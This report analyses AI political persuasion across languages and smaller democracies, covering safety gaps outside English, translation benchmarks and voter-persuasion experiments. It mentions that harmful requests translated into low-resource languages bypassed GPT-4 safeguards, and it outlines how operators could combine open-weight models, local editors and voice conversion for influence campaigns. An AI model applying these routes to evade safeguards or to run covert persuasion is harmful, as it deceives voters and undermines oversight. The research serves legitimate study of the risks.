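# AI persuasion across languages and the exposure of smaller democracies

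## How could language and country size change the risk from AI persuasion?

AI persuasion is the use of AI systems, mostly chatbots and text generators, to change what people believe or how they act. In politics, it includes chatbots that argue for a candidate, fake accounts that appear to agree with one another, and cloned voices that make politicians seem to say things they never said. Researchers have studied it mainly among English speakers in large countries. Voters in a smaller democracy (here, a country with competitive elections and fewer than about 20 million registered voters) may speak a language that AI models handle less well and that AI companies and social platforms monitor less closely. It isn't clear whether this makes them safer or more exposed.

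The basic words need fixing first, because researchers use them differently. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a Google DeepMind study, nest them like this:

- Persuasion is any influence aimed at changing a person's beliefs or behaviour, honest argument included.
- Manipulation is persuasion that gets around a person's ability to reason, for instance by exploiting a bias.
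- Deception is manipulation that deliberately causes a false belief.

Some authors keep "persuasion" for honest, reasoned argument alone, as the review *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) notes.

A persuasion effect is the difference in attitude or vote intention that a message or conversation causes, compared with a stated alternative. Akbulut and colleagues asked people to rate a belief from 0 to 100 before and after they either talked with a model or read a set of information cards. The cards also leaned to one side, so the study measured the effect of talking to a model compared with one-sided reading. Across 10,101 participants in the UK, the US and India, the results differed significantly by country, and the team warned that findings from one region may not hold in another.

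### Why models handle some languages better than others

A language model is a program that learns from a huge body of text to predict what comes next, which lets it write, translate and converse. Developers first break the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. IES (2026), a research institute in Lublin, explains that a model needs trillions of tokens to learn cultural nuance, the difference between formal and informal speech, and correct grammar. Grammar is especially hard to learn in languages with many case endings, because each noun has many forms and any one form appears less often in the text.

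Low-resource languages have little digital text and speech for training and testing AI models, while high-resource languages have a lot. A language with many speakers can still be low-resource. In *Understanding and Countering Dis/Misinformation from a Multilingual and Minority Language Perspective*, Erdocia and Walsh (2026) classify roughly 90% of the world's 7,000 or more living languages as low-resource and report that only about a hundred have a meaningful place in training data. Models have improved since the first chatbots, but in *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*, Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues (2026) report that recent evaluations still show large and uneven gaps between English and African languages.

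Training text differs between languages in content as well as quantity. Schroeder and colleagues point out that a government that controls its domestic press has more influence over a model's training text in the national language. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found that a model's measured political positions shift with the language of the test, though it also cites a study of five Western European languages in which they hardly changed.

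A model that can write a good campaign speech can also write propaganda. Developers try to limit this with safeguards, which are measures to stop people from using a model for harm. They train the model to refuse harmful requests, filter requests and answers, and monitor accounts. The refusal rate is the share of harmful requests that a model declines. Filtering often relies on a safety classifier, a separate model that labels text as safe or unsafe. Account monitoring doesn't prevent misuse of an open-weight model, because anyone can download its parameters and run it without the developer's supervision.

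Most of this safety work happens in English. *Tutoring Large Language Models to be Domain-adaptive, Precise and Safe* (2026) describes both content filtering and red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) as predominantly English-centred. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026) found only a few papers on multilingual safety training data. Developers rely on English because the datasets already exist, and machine-translating them is quicker than finding native speakers to write new ones. According to *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), one newer safety classifier covers 17 languages and another covers 119, but both rely heavily on translated English examples. Those examples won't include local slurs or party nicknames that don't exist in English.

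The translations can also be bad. Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru (2026), in *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets*, found that the Hausa portion of one dataset fell below the quality threshold set by the dataset's makers, while the Swahili portion, produced by the same process, passed comfortably. They take this as evidence that developers could close such gaps. *Taiwan Safety Benchmark and Breeze Guard* (2026) cites a survey of nearly 300 safety publications in which even high-resource languages other than English got minimal attention.

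### What a persuasion attempt has to get through

Suppose somebody wants to shift votes with AI. The attempt may belong to an influence operation, which is a coordinated and concealed effort to shape public opinion, foreign or domestic. It will involve synthetic content, meaning text, audio, images or video generated by AI, and perhaps a deepfake, which is synthetic content that imitates a real person. To matter on election day it has to pass five links:

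1. Production: a model can make the content in the voters' language.
2. Compliance: the model agrees to make it.
3. Reach: the content gets in front of voters.
4. Response: nobody removes or rebuts it in time.
5. Effect: it changes votes.

An attempt at AI persuasion fails if any one of its steps fails. A model that writes flawless Latvian propaganda on request is worrying, but it has completed only two of those steps, complying with the request and producing the text.

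| Link | What language could change | What country size could change | What the political system could change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production | Fluency, idiom, local knowledge | Little directly | State media's share of the training text |
| Compliance | Refusals and filters, built mostly in English | Little directly | Little, though a state can run its own open-weight model |
| Reach | Which audiences and channels the content can enter | The cost of covering the electorate | State-run accounts, blocked platforms |
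| Response | Moderators, classifiers and fact-checkers who know the language | How much attention platforms give the market | Press freedom, pressure on fact-checkers |
| Effect | Whether the text sounds like a neighbour or a foreigner | How many votes decide the result | Trust, polarisation |

Learning a country's language and politics costs an outsider about the same whether it has 2 million voters or 200 million, which used to make small countries poor value. But the cost of persuasion itself rises with the number of voters. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) estimated that persuading one voter costs $48 to $74 by chatbot, against $100 by traditional campaigning. If those figures held everywhere, which nobody has shown, using chatbots to shift 1% of the electorate would cost about $1 million to $1.5 million in a country with 2 million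 voters, and a hundred times as much in one with 200 million. So if AI removes most of the cost of learning the language, small countries could become relatively cheap targets.

However, the same paper judged the danger to be modest at the time, though likely to grow with chatbot use, because it is hard to get large numbers of voters to talk to a persuasive chatbot. Reach also depends on who is online. Schroeder and colleagues cite an estimate that 36% of people in the International Telecommunication Union's Africa region used the internet in 2025, against 74% worldwide. They add that the connected minority includes many of the journalists, officials and teachers who pass news on to everyone else.

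Response consists largely of moderation, in which platforms find, label, demote or remove content that breaks their rules or the law. Fact-checkers, journalists and rival candidates also respond. In the EU, the Digital Services Act (DSA) requires large platforms to assess risks to elections and report their moderation staff by language. Response can go badly wrong in a hybrid regime, where the government holds elections but tilts them in its own favour. Schroeder and colleagues recount that Facebook suspended government-linked accounts for coordinated fake activity during Uganda's 2021 election, and was then blocked itself.

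People take the effect of AI persuasion for granted more often than any other part of the risk. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), a field experiment, gives its result in its title. If that result holds elsewhere, AI persuasion could change very few votes even in a language in which models write well and refuse nothing.

### Is a small language a shield or a weak point?

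A small language may help protect its speakers from foreign persuasion because outsiders make recognizable mistakes. A foreign operator may get word endings wrong or not know which village a joke is about, and a model with little training text in the language makes similar errors. Schroeder and colleagues stress that grammatical text is still a long way from persuasive text, and that factual and cultural errors make fake personas easier to spot. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) provides a little direct evidence. Its developers tried to misuse the open model for influence operations in several mid-to-low-resource languages, giving it detailed instructions and real examples and asking for biographies of fake journalists, social media posts and short articles. They could not get the text past common free AI-text detectors. However, they tested only one model, and voters don't run posts through a detector.

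The need for translation has also slowed the spread of false claims from English into other languages. Erdocia and Walsh report that for years Irish fact-checkers saw false claims in English that reached their continental colleagues only after someone had translated them. This delay is now shrinking, plausibly because AI translation has become so quick.

The opposite view starts from that shrinking delay. It holds that small languages are a weak point because models write them well enough and hardly anyone monitors their use. The Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence and Elections, which advised the Norwegian government, concluded in *Artificial Intelligence and Democratic Elections* (2025) that AI lowers linguistic barriers to covert influence and, to some extent, cultural ones. Defences also lag. In a 2023 test that *AlbanianLLMSafety* (2026) describes, harmful requests translated into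 low-resource languages got past the safeguards of GPT-4, then a leading model, 79% of the time. There may also be few moderators and fact-checkers who read the language.

How well AI must write a language to persuade its speakers depends on the method. A fake neighbour who can hold up a long conversation would need to write it very well, but repeating a claim may require much less skill. *AI and election interference*, from Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency, cites studies in which people more often judged a claim true after meeting it repeatedly, even when it was false. Clumsy text that nobody takes down could therefore persuade some people through repetition. The pro-Russian Pravda network, which copies its material into dozens of languages, has set up a news site in Irish. Erdocia and Walsh report that fact-checkers found it through informal contacts, because nobody was monitoring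 Irish systematically. The site shows that adding a very small language now costs almost nothing, but it is much weaker evidence of danger, since virtually all Irish speakers also read English.

Both hypotheses can be true of the same language, because scarce data hampers both the attacker's production and the defender's response. Schroeder and colleagues call this a "double asymmetry". The scarcity probably hampers attackers less, because they can switch to a regional or colonial language, use pictures, or pay a local person to fix the text and post it from a trusted account, while moderators have to deal with whatever arrives. For this reason, Schroeder and colleagues expect mixed operations, in which people supply the language and credibility and AI supplies the volume, before any fully automated ones.

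The disagreement, then, is largely about timing. If models learn to write persuasively in a language before classifiers and moderators can handle it, there will be a dangerous period until those defenses catch up. If both improve together, the language will gradually stop protecting its speakers, but better moderation will largely replace that protection.

Some researchers would reject the premise of this argument. Erdocia and Walsh cite Simon, Altay and Mercier, who hold that the supply of misinformation never limited its influence. If so, better production changes little in any language. Macko and Anantha Ramakrishnan (2025) contrasted that view with the worry about overlooked "longtail" contexts and examined collections of real disinformation. They found more machine-written text after ChatGPT's release, with patterns that varied by language and platform. So people who spread disinformation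 do use the tools, but this finding doesn't show whether they influenced voters.

### Why language and size need separating

Latvia and Ireland both have far fewer than 20 million voters, and Bangladesh and the United States have far more. Voters in Latvia and Bangladesh mostly use less-resourced languages, while those in Ireland and the United States mostly use English. If Latvia turned out to be more exposed than the United States, that comparison alone wouldn't show whether language or size was the reason, because the two countries differ in both. Latvia could also be compared with Ireland to examine the effect of language, and with Bangladesh to examine the effect of size.

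Ireland is a small country with no language barrier against falsehoods from Britain and the United States. Erdocia and Walsh describe these falsehoods arriving instantly, including a conspiracy theory about population replacement that its promoters adapted to Irish history. During the 2023 Dublin riots, foreign-run accounts posed as Irish users. However, Irish voters benefit from safeguards and moderation built for English.

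Bangladesh is the reverse case. Bangla has hundreds of millions of speakers, yet Coda Story, an online magazine, described it in the early period of chatbots as largely outside technology companies' priorities. If Bangla-speaking voters turn out to be poorly protected, it won't be because the electorate is small.

Latvia is a small country with a small national language, but propaganda also reaches it in Russian. Re:Baltica's *Fear still sells. What marked the election campaign in Latvia* (2026) found no increase in foreign disinformation before the October 2026 election. It did find a steady flow of Russian and Belarusian propaganda, spread mainly by Russian-speaking bloggers. Russian is a high-resource language, so a model's weakness in Latvian does not slow that material. Re:Baltica also describes disinformation as a routine tool of one domestic party, Latvia First, whose politicians can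 write Latvian without a model's help. Baltic fact-checkers have had to adapt to both sources. BECID, a regional hub, plans original Russian-language work on Kremlin narratives and uses the national languages for local claims.

The United States has the same complication on a smaller scale. Aspen Digital's *Language based Influence Operations* (2024) warned about the risk to voters who speak Korean, Hindi, Tagalog, Vietnamese or Arabic, whom earlier attackers had not prioritized. Whether a language counts as small depends on where the voter lives. Hindi, for example, is a minority language in American elections despite its enormous number of speakers in India.

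A country's politics can matter more than its language or size. Danish authorities reported no major foreign influence campaign before Denmark's March 2026 election. Shapovalova and Dukach, two disinformation analysts, checked more than 40 Danish political and media channels on TikTok and found no sign of coordinated bots. They attribute this to high trust, strong news media and few divisions to exploit, and they contrast Denmark with Hungary, where recent reporting indicated far more Russian activity around the elections. They offered this explanation after the fact, and they measured only part of what Danes see online. Still, neither size nor language easily explains the contrast, since both countries have fewer than 20 million voters and English is not the main language of either.

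## How well do current models write and speak smaller languages?

The strongest models of 2026 translate into Icelandic and Maltese, which each have about half a million speakers or fewer, about as accurately as into German. They still lose a good deal of meaning when translating into Kinyarwanda, Fijian and Quechua. Models therefore don't necessarily write a small language badly, and the differences come mostly from how developers build them.

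### Where the gap comes from

A language's share of the web roughly indicates how much training text is available in it. *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026), a test of 30 languages made at the language-services company RWS, lists each language's share of the pages in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. English has 41%, German 6%, Czech 1.15%, Albanian 0.053% and Fijian about 0.0001%. Tagalog has about 80 million speakers and Czech about 10 million, yet Czech has more than a hundred times as many pages, because English dominates the Philippine web.

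The imbalance matters even before a model starts learning, when developers build its tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens. The usual method, byte-pair encoding, starts from single characters, merges the pair that occurs most often into a new token, and repeats. *Reducing Tokenization Premiums for Low-Resource Languages* (Churchill and Skiena, 2026) illustrates this with the phrase "she shakes shoes". The first merge joins *s* and *h*, the second a space and *sh*, and the third *e* and *s*, which reduces 16 characters, counting spaces, to nine tokens. In a real training text most of the frequent pairs are English, so English words become one or two tokens each, while words in rarer scripts stay split into fragments that can be smaller than a letter.

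The same sentence can take many more tokens in other languages than in English. In 2023 Tom's Hardware reported, in *AI Fees Up to 15x Cheaper for English Than Other Languages*, that one sentence took 17 tokens in English and eleven times as many, or roughly 190, in Burmese. The difference was smaller for European languages. *Language Model Tokenizers Introduce Unfairness Between Languages* (2023) found that GPT-4 needed about 1.6 times as many tokens for Italian as for English and 2.6 times as many for Bulgarian.

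Newer tokenisers have removed much of the gap in token counts between English and other languages. *Hello GPT-4o*, from OpenAI, reports that a short greeting in Telugu took 159 tokens with the company's old tokeniser and 45 with the new one. Churchill and Skiena compared 997 sentences with their English versions and found that Armenian needed ten times as many tokens as English on GPT-4's tokeniser, but only 1.8 times as many on GPT-4o's. Amharic still needed 5.9 times as many. *The African Language Tax* (Somide, 2026) puts Amharic at 7.4 times English on the tokeniser that GPT-4o and GPT-5 share, and Hausa, which uses the Latin alphabet, at only 1.35 times. Churchill and Skiena's figure for Amharic is the better one for equal content, because Somide compares tokens per word and Amharic fits a sentence into fewer, longer words.

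The extra cost of generating text in Amharic would matter to a bank that answers a million customers a month, the kind of case Somide works through, but it would hardly matter to a propagandist. At the prices Somide used for GPT-5, 10,000 posts of 200 words each would cost about $180 in Amharic and $24 in English. Heavy fragmentation of words into tokens is more useful as a warning sign, since earlier research that Somide cites links it to lower model quality.

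Models trained on many languages together can use much of what they learn in one language to answer in another, which makes the gap much narrower than it would otherwise be. For example, a model trained on text about inflation that is mainly in English can usually discuss the subject in Albanian. This transfer probably works better for facts and general arguments than for style. It also can't supply information that nobody has written down in a larger language, such as a dispute between two local mayors.

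### How the strongest models score

Developers mostly report scores on exam-style tests, which benefit from this transfer. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 (September 2026) reports an average of 94.0% on Global-MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge in 42 languages that range from French and German to Yoruba, Igbo and Chichewa. The model averages 93.0% on MILU, which covers ten Indian languages and English and includes questions about local culture. Its predecessor, Claude Fable 5, scored 93.6% and 92.9%, so neither test leaves much room for improvement.

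However, an average can hide low scores in individual languages. If 36 of the 42 languages scored 96%, the other six could average 82% and the overall average would still be 94%. An older Anthropic page, *Multilingual support*, is more useful because it lists each language's score as a percentage of the English score, but it only covers models up to 2025.

*HealMed* (2026) tested fourteen models on medical questions in English and translated into eight other languages. Average accuracy was lower in all eight than in English. Proprietary models, which developers keep on their own servers, scored 79% to 84% in Thai, Swahili and Zulu. No open-source or specialised medical model scored above 60% in those languages. The best of these overall, Qwen3-32B, scored 21.7 percentage points lower in the lower-resource group of languages than in the higher-resource group.

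Translation gives a more detailed comparison. Burkert and colleagues had each model translate 100 English sentences into another language and then, in a separate request, back into English. Three small models graded how much of the original meaning survived. On a sample of 300 translations, their average grades correlated well (0.78) with those of three professional linguists. The scores below, on a scale from 0 to 1, are for GPT-5.5 at its high reasoning setting on the 50 hardest sentences. English has no score because every test starts and ends in English, so German serves as the comparison.

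| Language | Speakers (millions) | Share of web pages | GPT-5.5 | Claude Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 135 | 5.98% | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| Czech | 10 | 1.15% | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| Finnish | 5.5 | 0.37% | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| Albanian | 6–7 | 0.053% | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Icelandic | 0.37 | 0.038% | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Tagalog | 80 | 0.010% | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| Khmer | 17 | 0.009% | 0.86 | 0.79 |
| Maltese | 0.52 | 0.003% | 0.88 | 0.92 |
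| Kinyarwanda | 13 | 0.003% | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| Fijian | 0.35 | 0.0001% | 0.65 | 0.62 |

A language's average score across all 53 models correlates strongly (0.86) with the logarithm of its share of web pages. But Maltese and Kinyarwanda have the same share and very different scores. Burkert and colleagues suggest that Maltese, an official EU language, benefits from carefully made translations and steady institutional investment. If they are right, EU membership has made some small languages easier for models to write, and therefore easier for propagandists to use.

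Finnish scores much lower than Icelandic, even though it has about ten times Icelandic's share of the web. GPT-5.5 does no better in Indonesian (0.77) or Basque (0.75) than in Finnish. One possible reason is that Finnish, Indonesian and Basque each use the same pronoun for "he" and "she", while many of the hard sentences depend on who did what to whom. A model could write faultless Finnish and still get the person wrong when translating back into English. If so, the test understates how well models write Finnish. It would also somewhat understate how well they write Tagalog, Kinyarwanda and Fijian, which don't distinguish "he" from "she" either. Burkert and colleagues warn that their scores reflect both a model's ability and the difficulty of translating between two particular languages.

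Since 2024 the gap has narrowed, mainly because the low scores have risen. GPT-4o, from May 2024, already scored 0.89 in German and 0.90 in Albanian, and GPT-5.5 is barely better in either, but the score rose from 0.66 to 0.86 in Khmer and from 0.65 to 0.81 in Tamil. The trend line across models rises from 0.33 to 0.51 for the ten languages with the fewest resources, and from 0.82 to 0.85 for the best-resourced group. The best recent models reach about 0.74 in those ten languages. Some of the gain comes from reasoning, the steps a model writes out before it answers. With reasoning switched off, GPT-5.5 scores 0.66 in Finnish, no better than GPT-4o. The newest models in the test came out in June 2026, so today's scores are probably higher.

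*Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (2026) applies a harsher version of the same idea, passing a text through four languages in turn before returning it to English. Google's Gemini 3 Flash scores 93.0 out of 100 on chains of high-resource languages and 79.4 on chains of low-resource ones. The next-best model on the low-resource chains, Qwen3.5-397B, scores 64.4. Errors accumulate along a chain, so these figures exaggerate how badly a model would do in any single language. Still, they suggest that the choice of model matters much more in small languages than in large ones.

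### What the tests leave out

Most multilingual tests measure knowledge with multiple-choice questions, and many are translated from English. MMLU-ProX, for example, is an English exam translated into 29 languages. Burkert and colleagues point out that a model can answer such questions correctly without any feel for the language's grammar. It only has to choose an answer, not write one. MultiLoKo has questions about local matters in 31 languages, but it too measures knowledge rather than writing.

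Round-trip translation requires the model to write in the language being tested, but the human and machine graders saw only the English at either end and were instructed to ignore differences in wording and register. A stiff, word-for-word Icelandic sentence could come back as perfect English and get full marks. Icelandic's score of 0.92 therefore shows that the meaning survived, but it doesn't show whether Icelanders would think a native speaker wrote the text. Testing that would require showing generated political text to native speakers, which none of the tests described here did. The Apertus developers' trial of fake journalists and posts came closer to real propaganda, but it used AI-text detectors instead of readers.

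One result of the translation test is relevant to propaganda, which is that models scored lowest on sentences that imply their meaning. The average score was 0.62 for allusions and other unstated content, 0.63 for a group that includes irony, hedging and indirect accusation, and 0.79 for plain sentences. One sample sentence denies accusing a man of lying while suggesting that he lied, a common form of political attack. The strongest model preserved the meaning well even where the average model failed, so this is mainly a limitation of weaker models.

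Burkert and colleagues also tested grammar. For each language, linguists wrote sentences meant to trick models, and the final test used 100 of them, half with an error and half without. The models had to tell which were which. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the best two, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Fable 5, reached only 0.36, and 29 of the 53 models did no better than chance. This sounds worse than it is. The linguists had picked the hardest sentences they could find, and on ordinary errors a sample of the same models scored between 0.68 and 0.94. (The grammar scores can't rank languages against one another, because each language has its own sentences.)

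Mistakes of this kind probably wouldn't expose a fake persona very often, because many of the test's errors are ones that native speakers make themselves. In one Finnish example, the phrase for "to Thailand" has the wrong case ending, and three of the five models used to select the sentences missed it. A Finn who saw that ending in a post might well assume that another Finn had been careless. A Khmer example has the wrong counting word for clothes, which may be more likely to give a persona away. The test shows that models overlook such errors when checking a text, but it doesn't measure how often they make them when writing.

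The test doesn't cover dialect, because Burkert and colleagues chose languages with a settled written standard so that every sentence had a clear right answer. They left out Kurdish, which has two competing standards and two scripts, and tested Arabic only in its formal written variety. People argue about politics online in much less formal language, so a model that scores well in standard Arabic may still sound too stiff in a neighbourhood chat group.

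### Voice and video

These scores don't cover speech or video. Claude, for instance, outputs only text, so cloning a politician's voice takes a different system, trained on recordings instead of web pages. A language could have plenty of written text but little recorded speech, or the reverse, so the table above can't show which languages have convincing voice clones.

Fake audio does not require a model that can write the language, because a damaging clip can be a few sentences long and a local accomplice can write the script. The accomplice can also speak the lines, and voice conversion software can then make the recording sound like someone else while keeping most of the speaker's rhythm and dialect. Lip-synchronisation, which alters the mouth in a video to match new audio, also depends on someone supplying good audio. Text-to-speech is more demanding because the system has to produce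 every sound itself, and a system trained on little speech in a language is likely to sound foreign.

If models handle a language badly, that probably protects its speakers less against a single fake recording than against thousands of generated posts. Whether native listeners would notice the fake depends on the clip as well as the language. People who have heard a prime minister for years may notice an odd vowel or a phrase she would never use, but a ten-second clip that sounds like it was recorded over a bad phone line gives them much less to go on.

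### Where language still gets in a propagandist's way

Models now know written Czech, Albanian, Icelandic and Maltese well enough that language should no longer stop anyone from producing propaganda in them. The same is probably true of Latvian and Slovak, which M-GATE didn't test but which, like Czech and Maltese, are official EU languages. An attacker doesn't need a leading commercial model. Gemma 4 31B, an open-weight model from Google that can run on one well-equipped computer, scores 0.89 in Icelandic and 0.84 in both Czech and Albanian. It remains uncertain whether the text sounds local, but a native speaker could fix much of what doesn't by editing.

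In languages such as Khmer and Tamil, performance depends heavily on the model. GPT-5.5 scores 0.86 in Khmer and Gemma 4 31B scores 0.72, while Mistral Medium 3.5, a commercial model that scores 0.84 in German without reasoning, scores 0.03. A propagandist must therefore choose between the models that write the language best, whose developers can monitor accounts, and open-weight models, many of which are noticeably worse. *HealMed* found the same gap in Thai, Swahili and Zulu. The gap may not last, as DeepSeek V4 Pro, a larger open-weight model, already scores 0.79 in Khmer with reasoning, the same as Claude Fable 5.

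Weak language ability could still limit AI persuasion in Kinyarwanda, Fijian and Quechua. Even the best models score only about 0.65 on hard sentences, and the average across all models is 0.29 for Fijian and 0.30 for Quechua. Someone running fake accounts in these languages would want a native speaker to check anything longer or subtler than a slogan. But few smaller democracies rely only on a language like these. Fiji comes close, though Fijians can also read propaganda in English.

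## Have AI models changed minds in languages other than English?

AI models have changed people's minds in Polish. Shortly before Poland's presidential election in May 2025, brief conversations with chatbots shifted people's preferences between the two main candidates about as much as similar conversations had in Canada, and roughly three times as much as in the United States. An experiment in Hebrew suggests the same, but the evidence is much weaker. None of these political experiments randomly assigned people to a language, so they can show that AI persuasion works outside English but not how much the language used strengthens or weakens it.

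### The same experiment in three elections

Lin, Czarnek and colleagues ran an experiment, with variations, before elections in the US, Canada and Poland, and reported it in December 2025 in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*. Participants rated their preference between the two main candidates from 0 to 100, chose the policy issue that mattered most to them and explained their views on it. (Half of the Americans chose a personal quality, such as integrity, instead.) Each person then exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot that had received their answers and was randomly assigned to argue for one of the candidates. Afterwards, participants rated the candidates again and said whom they would vote for if the election were held that day.

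The US experiment had 2,306 participants and ran from late August to early November 2024. Its chatbot used OpenAI's GPT-4o and could look things up online. According to Science in Poland's *AI chatbots can sway voters more than traditional political ads*, the Canadian experiment took place in the week before the April 2025 election and the Polish one in the two weeks before the first round of voting. The 1,530 Canadians talked to GPT or one of two open-weight models, DeepSeek and Llama. The 2,118 Poles talked to GPT or DeepSeek.

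On the 0 to 100 scale, people who had talked to opposing chatbots ended up 2.9 points apart in the US (95% interval 2.0 to 3.7), 10.0 points apart in Canada (7.5 to 12.6) and 9.9 points apart in Poland (6.7 to 13.2). The effects on vote choice, which the table gives in percentage points, look similar. For Canada and Poland, the table covers the standard version of the chatbot, which was free to use facts.

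| Election | Candidate | Effect on share choosing the candidate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, 2024 | Harris | 3.1 | 1.8 to 4.4 |
| US, 2024 | Trump | 2.2 | 1.0 to 3.4 |
| Canada, 2025 | Carney | 8.4 | 5.1 to 11.8 |
| Canada, 2025 | Poilievre | 9.8 | 6.7 to 12.9 |
| Poland, 2025, first round | Trzaskowski | 9.5 | 4.5 to 14.4 |
| Poland, 2025, first round | Nawrocki | 6.3 | 2.2 to 10.3 |
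| Poland, 2025, runoff | Trzaskowski | 11.4 | 6.5 to 16.3 |
| Poland, 2025, runoff | Nawrocki | 13.3 | 8.1 to 18.4 |

These effects are large compared with that of political advertising on vote choice, which Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, put at less than one percentage point. But every row compares people who talked to a chatbot supporting one candidate with people who talked to a chatbot supporting the opponent, so each figure combines the effects of two chatbots arguing for opposing candidates. Lin and colleagues' before-and-after comparisons come closer to the effect of a single chatbot, and they show smaller changes. Support for Poilievre rose by 7.2 points after a conversation with the chatbot supporting him, and support for Carney rose by 5.0 points after a conversation with his. In the US, support rose by 2.1 points for Harris and 1.4 points for Trump.

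It is uncertain how much of this effect would persist outside a survey. In the review file for Rand's *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* (the same study in manuscript), one of the journal's referees objected that people who agree to chat with a bot may be more open to its arguments than other voters. According to the same file, about 34% of the American effect remained after 41 days. The eight-week field experiment with stealth AI persuasion is another reason for caution, because it had little effect on political views.

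According to a Nature Asia press release, *Artificial intelligence* (2025), participants knew the AI would try to persuade them. This seems wrong, at least for the US. Lin and colleagues told US participants that the AI was neutral, and they report explaining its instructions to persuade in the debriefing. The US experiment was therefore closer to covert persuasion than the press release suggests.

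### Language doesn't explain why Americans moved less

Canada allows a comparison between two countries whose participants probably used the same language. Canada has two official languages, and Lin and colleagues' supplement doesn't settle which of them participants used. But it labels the Polish example conversations as translations from Polish and prints the Canadian ones in English without such a label, so most or all of the Canadians probably took part in English.

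Canadians moved as far as Poles and more than three times as far as Americans. If the Canadians used English, as the Americans did, something other than language must account for most of the gap between Poland and the US.

Part of the gap between the US results and those from Canada and Poland comes from the experiments' design. Conversations about policy persuaded Americans more than conversations about personal qualities, and only the US experiment included the latter. Lin and colleagues' regression implies an effect of about 3.8 points for Americans who discussed policy and 1.9 for those who discussed personal qualities, so even the policy conversations fell well short of the 10 points in Canada and Poland. Only the American chatbot was also meant to discourage its candidate's opponents from voting, which may have used up some of its three messages.

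The rest probably has more to do with how firmly people had made up their minds. A regression based mainly on participants' earlier ratings accounts for 94% of the variation in their later ratings in the US, but only about 79% in Canada and Poland. Most Americans had presumably settled on a view of Donald Trump by autumn 2024, while Mark Carney had become Canada's prime minister only the month before the Canadian experiment.

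A fourth experiment supports this explanation. Lin and colleagues tested chatbots on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs, a subject on which far fewer people have fixed opinions. Among 193 participants who had no strong position at the start, those who talked to the "yes" chatbot ended up 22.7 points more favourable than those who talked to the "no" chatbot (17.0 to 28.5). So within English alone, the effect ranged from about 3 points to about 23, depending on the topic.

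Unlike the election experiments, this one had a neutral comparison, in which participants talked to a chatbot that argued that cats are better than dogs. Strong opponents of the measure who talked to the "yes" chatbot finished 14.8 points more favourable to it than strong opponents who discussed pets. Only 99 people were in that comparison, so the interval is wide (6.0 to 23.7), but it shows that a chatbot can move opinion even when the comparison group hasn't talked to an opposing chatbot.

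These results don't rule out an effect of language in Poland. The chatbots might have been less persuasive in Polish than they would have been in English, while some other feature of the Polish election made up for the difference. Lin and colleagues' exploratory analyses suggest what such features could be. In Canada, people who trusted AI more changed their views more, and in Poland, older people changed theirs less. Two countries that differ in age or in trust in AI would therefore get different results even if the chatbots used the same language in both.

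Applying the result to smaller democracies also requires further assumptions, because Poland and Canada each have well over 20 million voters and models have plenty of Polish text to learn from.

### How accurate were the chatbots in Polish?

Lin and colleagues had another AI system, Perplexity's, search the web and score the chatbots' statements from 0 (completely inaccurate) to 100 (completely accurate). The table shows the average scores in Poland, calculated from their regression, for all four versions of the chatbot: the standard one, one that had to avoid facts, one that had to ignore what the person said about themselves, and one that received the goal but little advice on how to argue.

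| Version of the chatbot | For Trzaskowski | For Nawrocki |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 82 | 75 |
| No facts | 80 | 75 |
| Not personalised | 83 | 71 |
| Little advice on how to argue | 81 | 74 |

The standard version averaged 79 for accuracy in Poland and 81 in Canada, so working in Polish reduced the models' accuracy little, if at all. Accuracy also differed little between models. GPT scored 83 when it argued for Trzaskowski and 75 when it argued for Nawrocki, and DeepSeek scored 80 and 75.

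In all three countries, the chatbots were less accurate when they argued for the candidate further to the right. The gap was 22.5 points in the US and, for the standard version, about 6 in Poland and 2 in Canada. Gabriela Czarnek, who co-wrote the study, told the news site Science in Poland that this matches earlier research in which right-leaning Americans shared more misleading content, and that models appear to reproduce such imbalances from society.

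The Polish scores deserve a little less trust than the American ones. Lin and colleagues checked Perplexity's ratings in two ways. The ratings correlated well with those of professional fact-checkers on 207 articles that Facebook had flagged (0.79, against 0.62 among the fact-checkers themselves), and a group of Democrats and Republicans broadly agreed with its ratings of 80 statements from the US experiment. Neither check covered Polish politics, so if Perplexity is less accurate on that subject, it may have missed errors that a Polish journalist would catch.

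### A Hebrew experiment with nobody left alone

For *Can (A)I Change Your Mind?*, Havin and Kleinman (2025) worked entirely in Hebrew. Israel, with about 7 million voters, is the only smaller democracy among the countries in these experiments. The questions were about very local issues, such as whether the courts have too much power relative to the government and whether an apartment building should have to undergo urban renewal when some of its owners object.

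Two hundred people answered five such questions with yes or no. A quarter of them then discussed the questions on Telegram with a chatbot based on GPT-4, and another quarter with a human. The other two groups read short paragraphs by a chatbot or by a human. Everyone knew whether the messages or paragraphs came from a chatbot or a human. To make the chatbot sound natural, a second model shortened each message and rephrased it in the style of the person the chatbot was talking to.

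In a Hebrew-language study, participants changed 19.2% of their answers after talking to a chatbot and 23.6% after talking to a human. They changed 18.4% after reading AI-written text and 21.2% after reading human-written text. Havin and Kleinman conclude that AI can persuade in Hebrew about as well as people can.

Everyone in the experiment met a persuader, so it can't show how many people would have changed their answers without one. When people answer the same yes-or-no question twice, some will switch without any persuasion, because they were undecided or clicked carelessly the first time. The chatbot's effect was about 4 points if 15% of answers would have changed anyway, and zero if 19% would have. Havin and Kleinman point out that their 99.9% confidence intervals exclude zero, but this shows very little, since the share of changed answers can't fall below zero.

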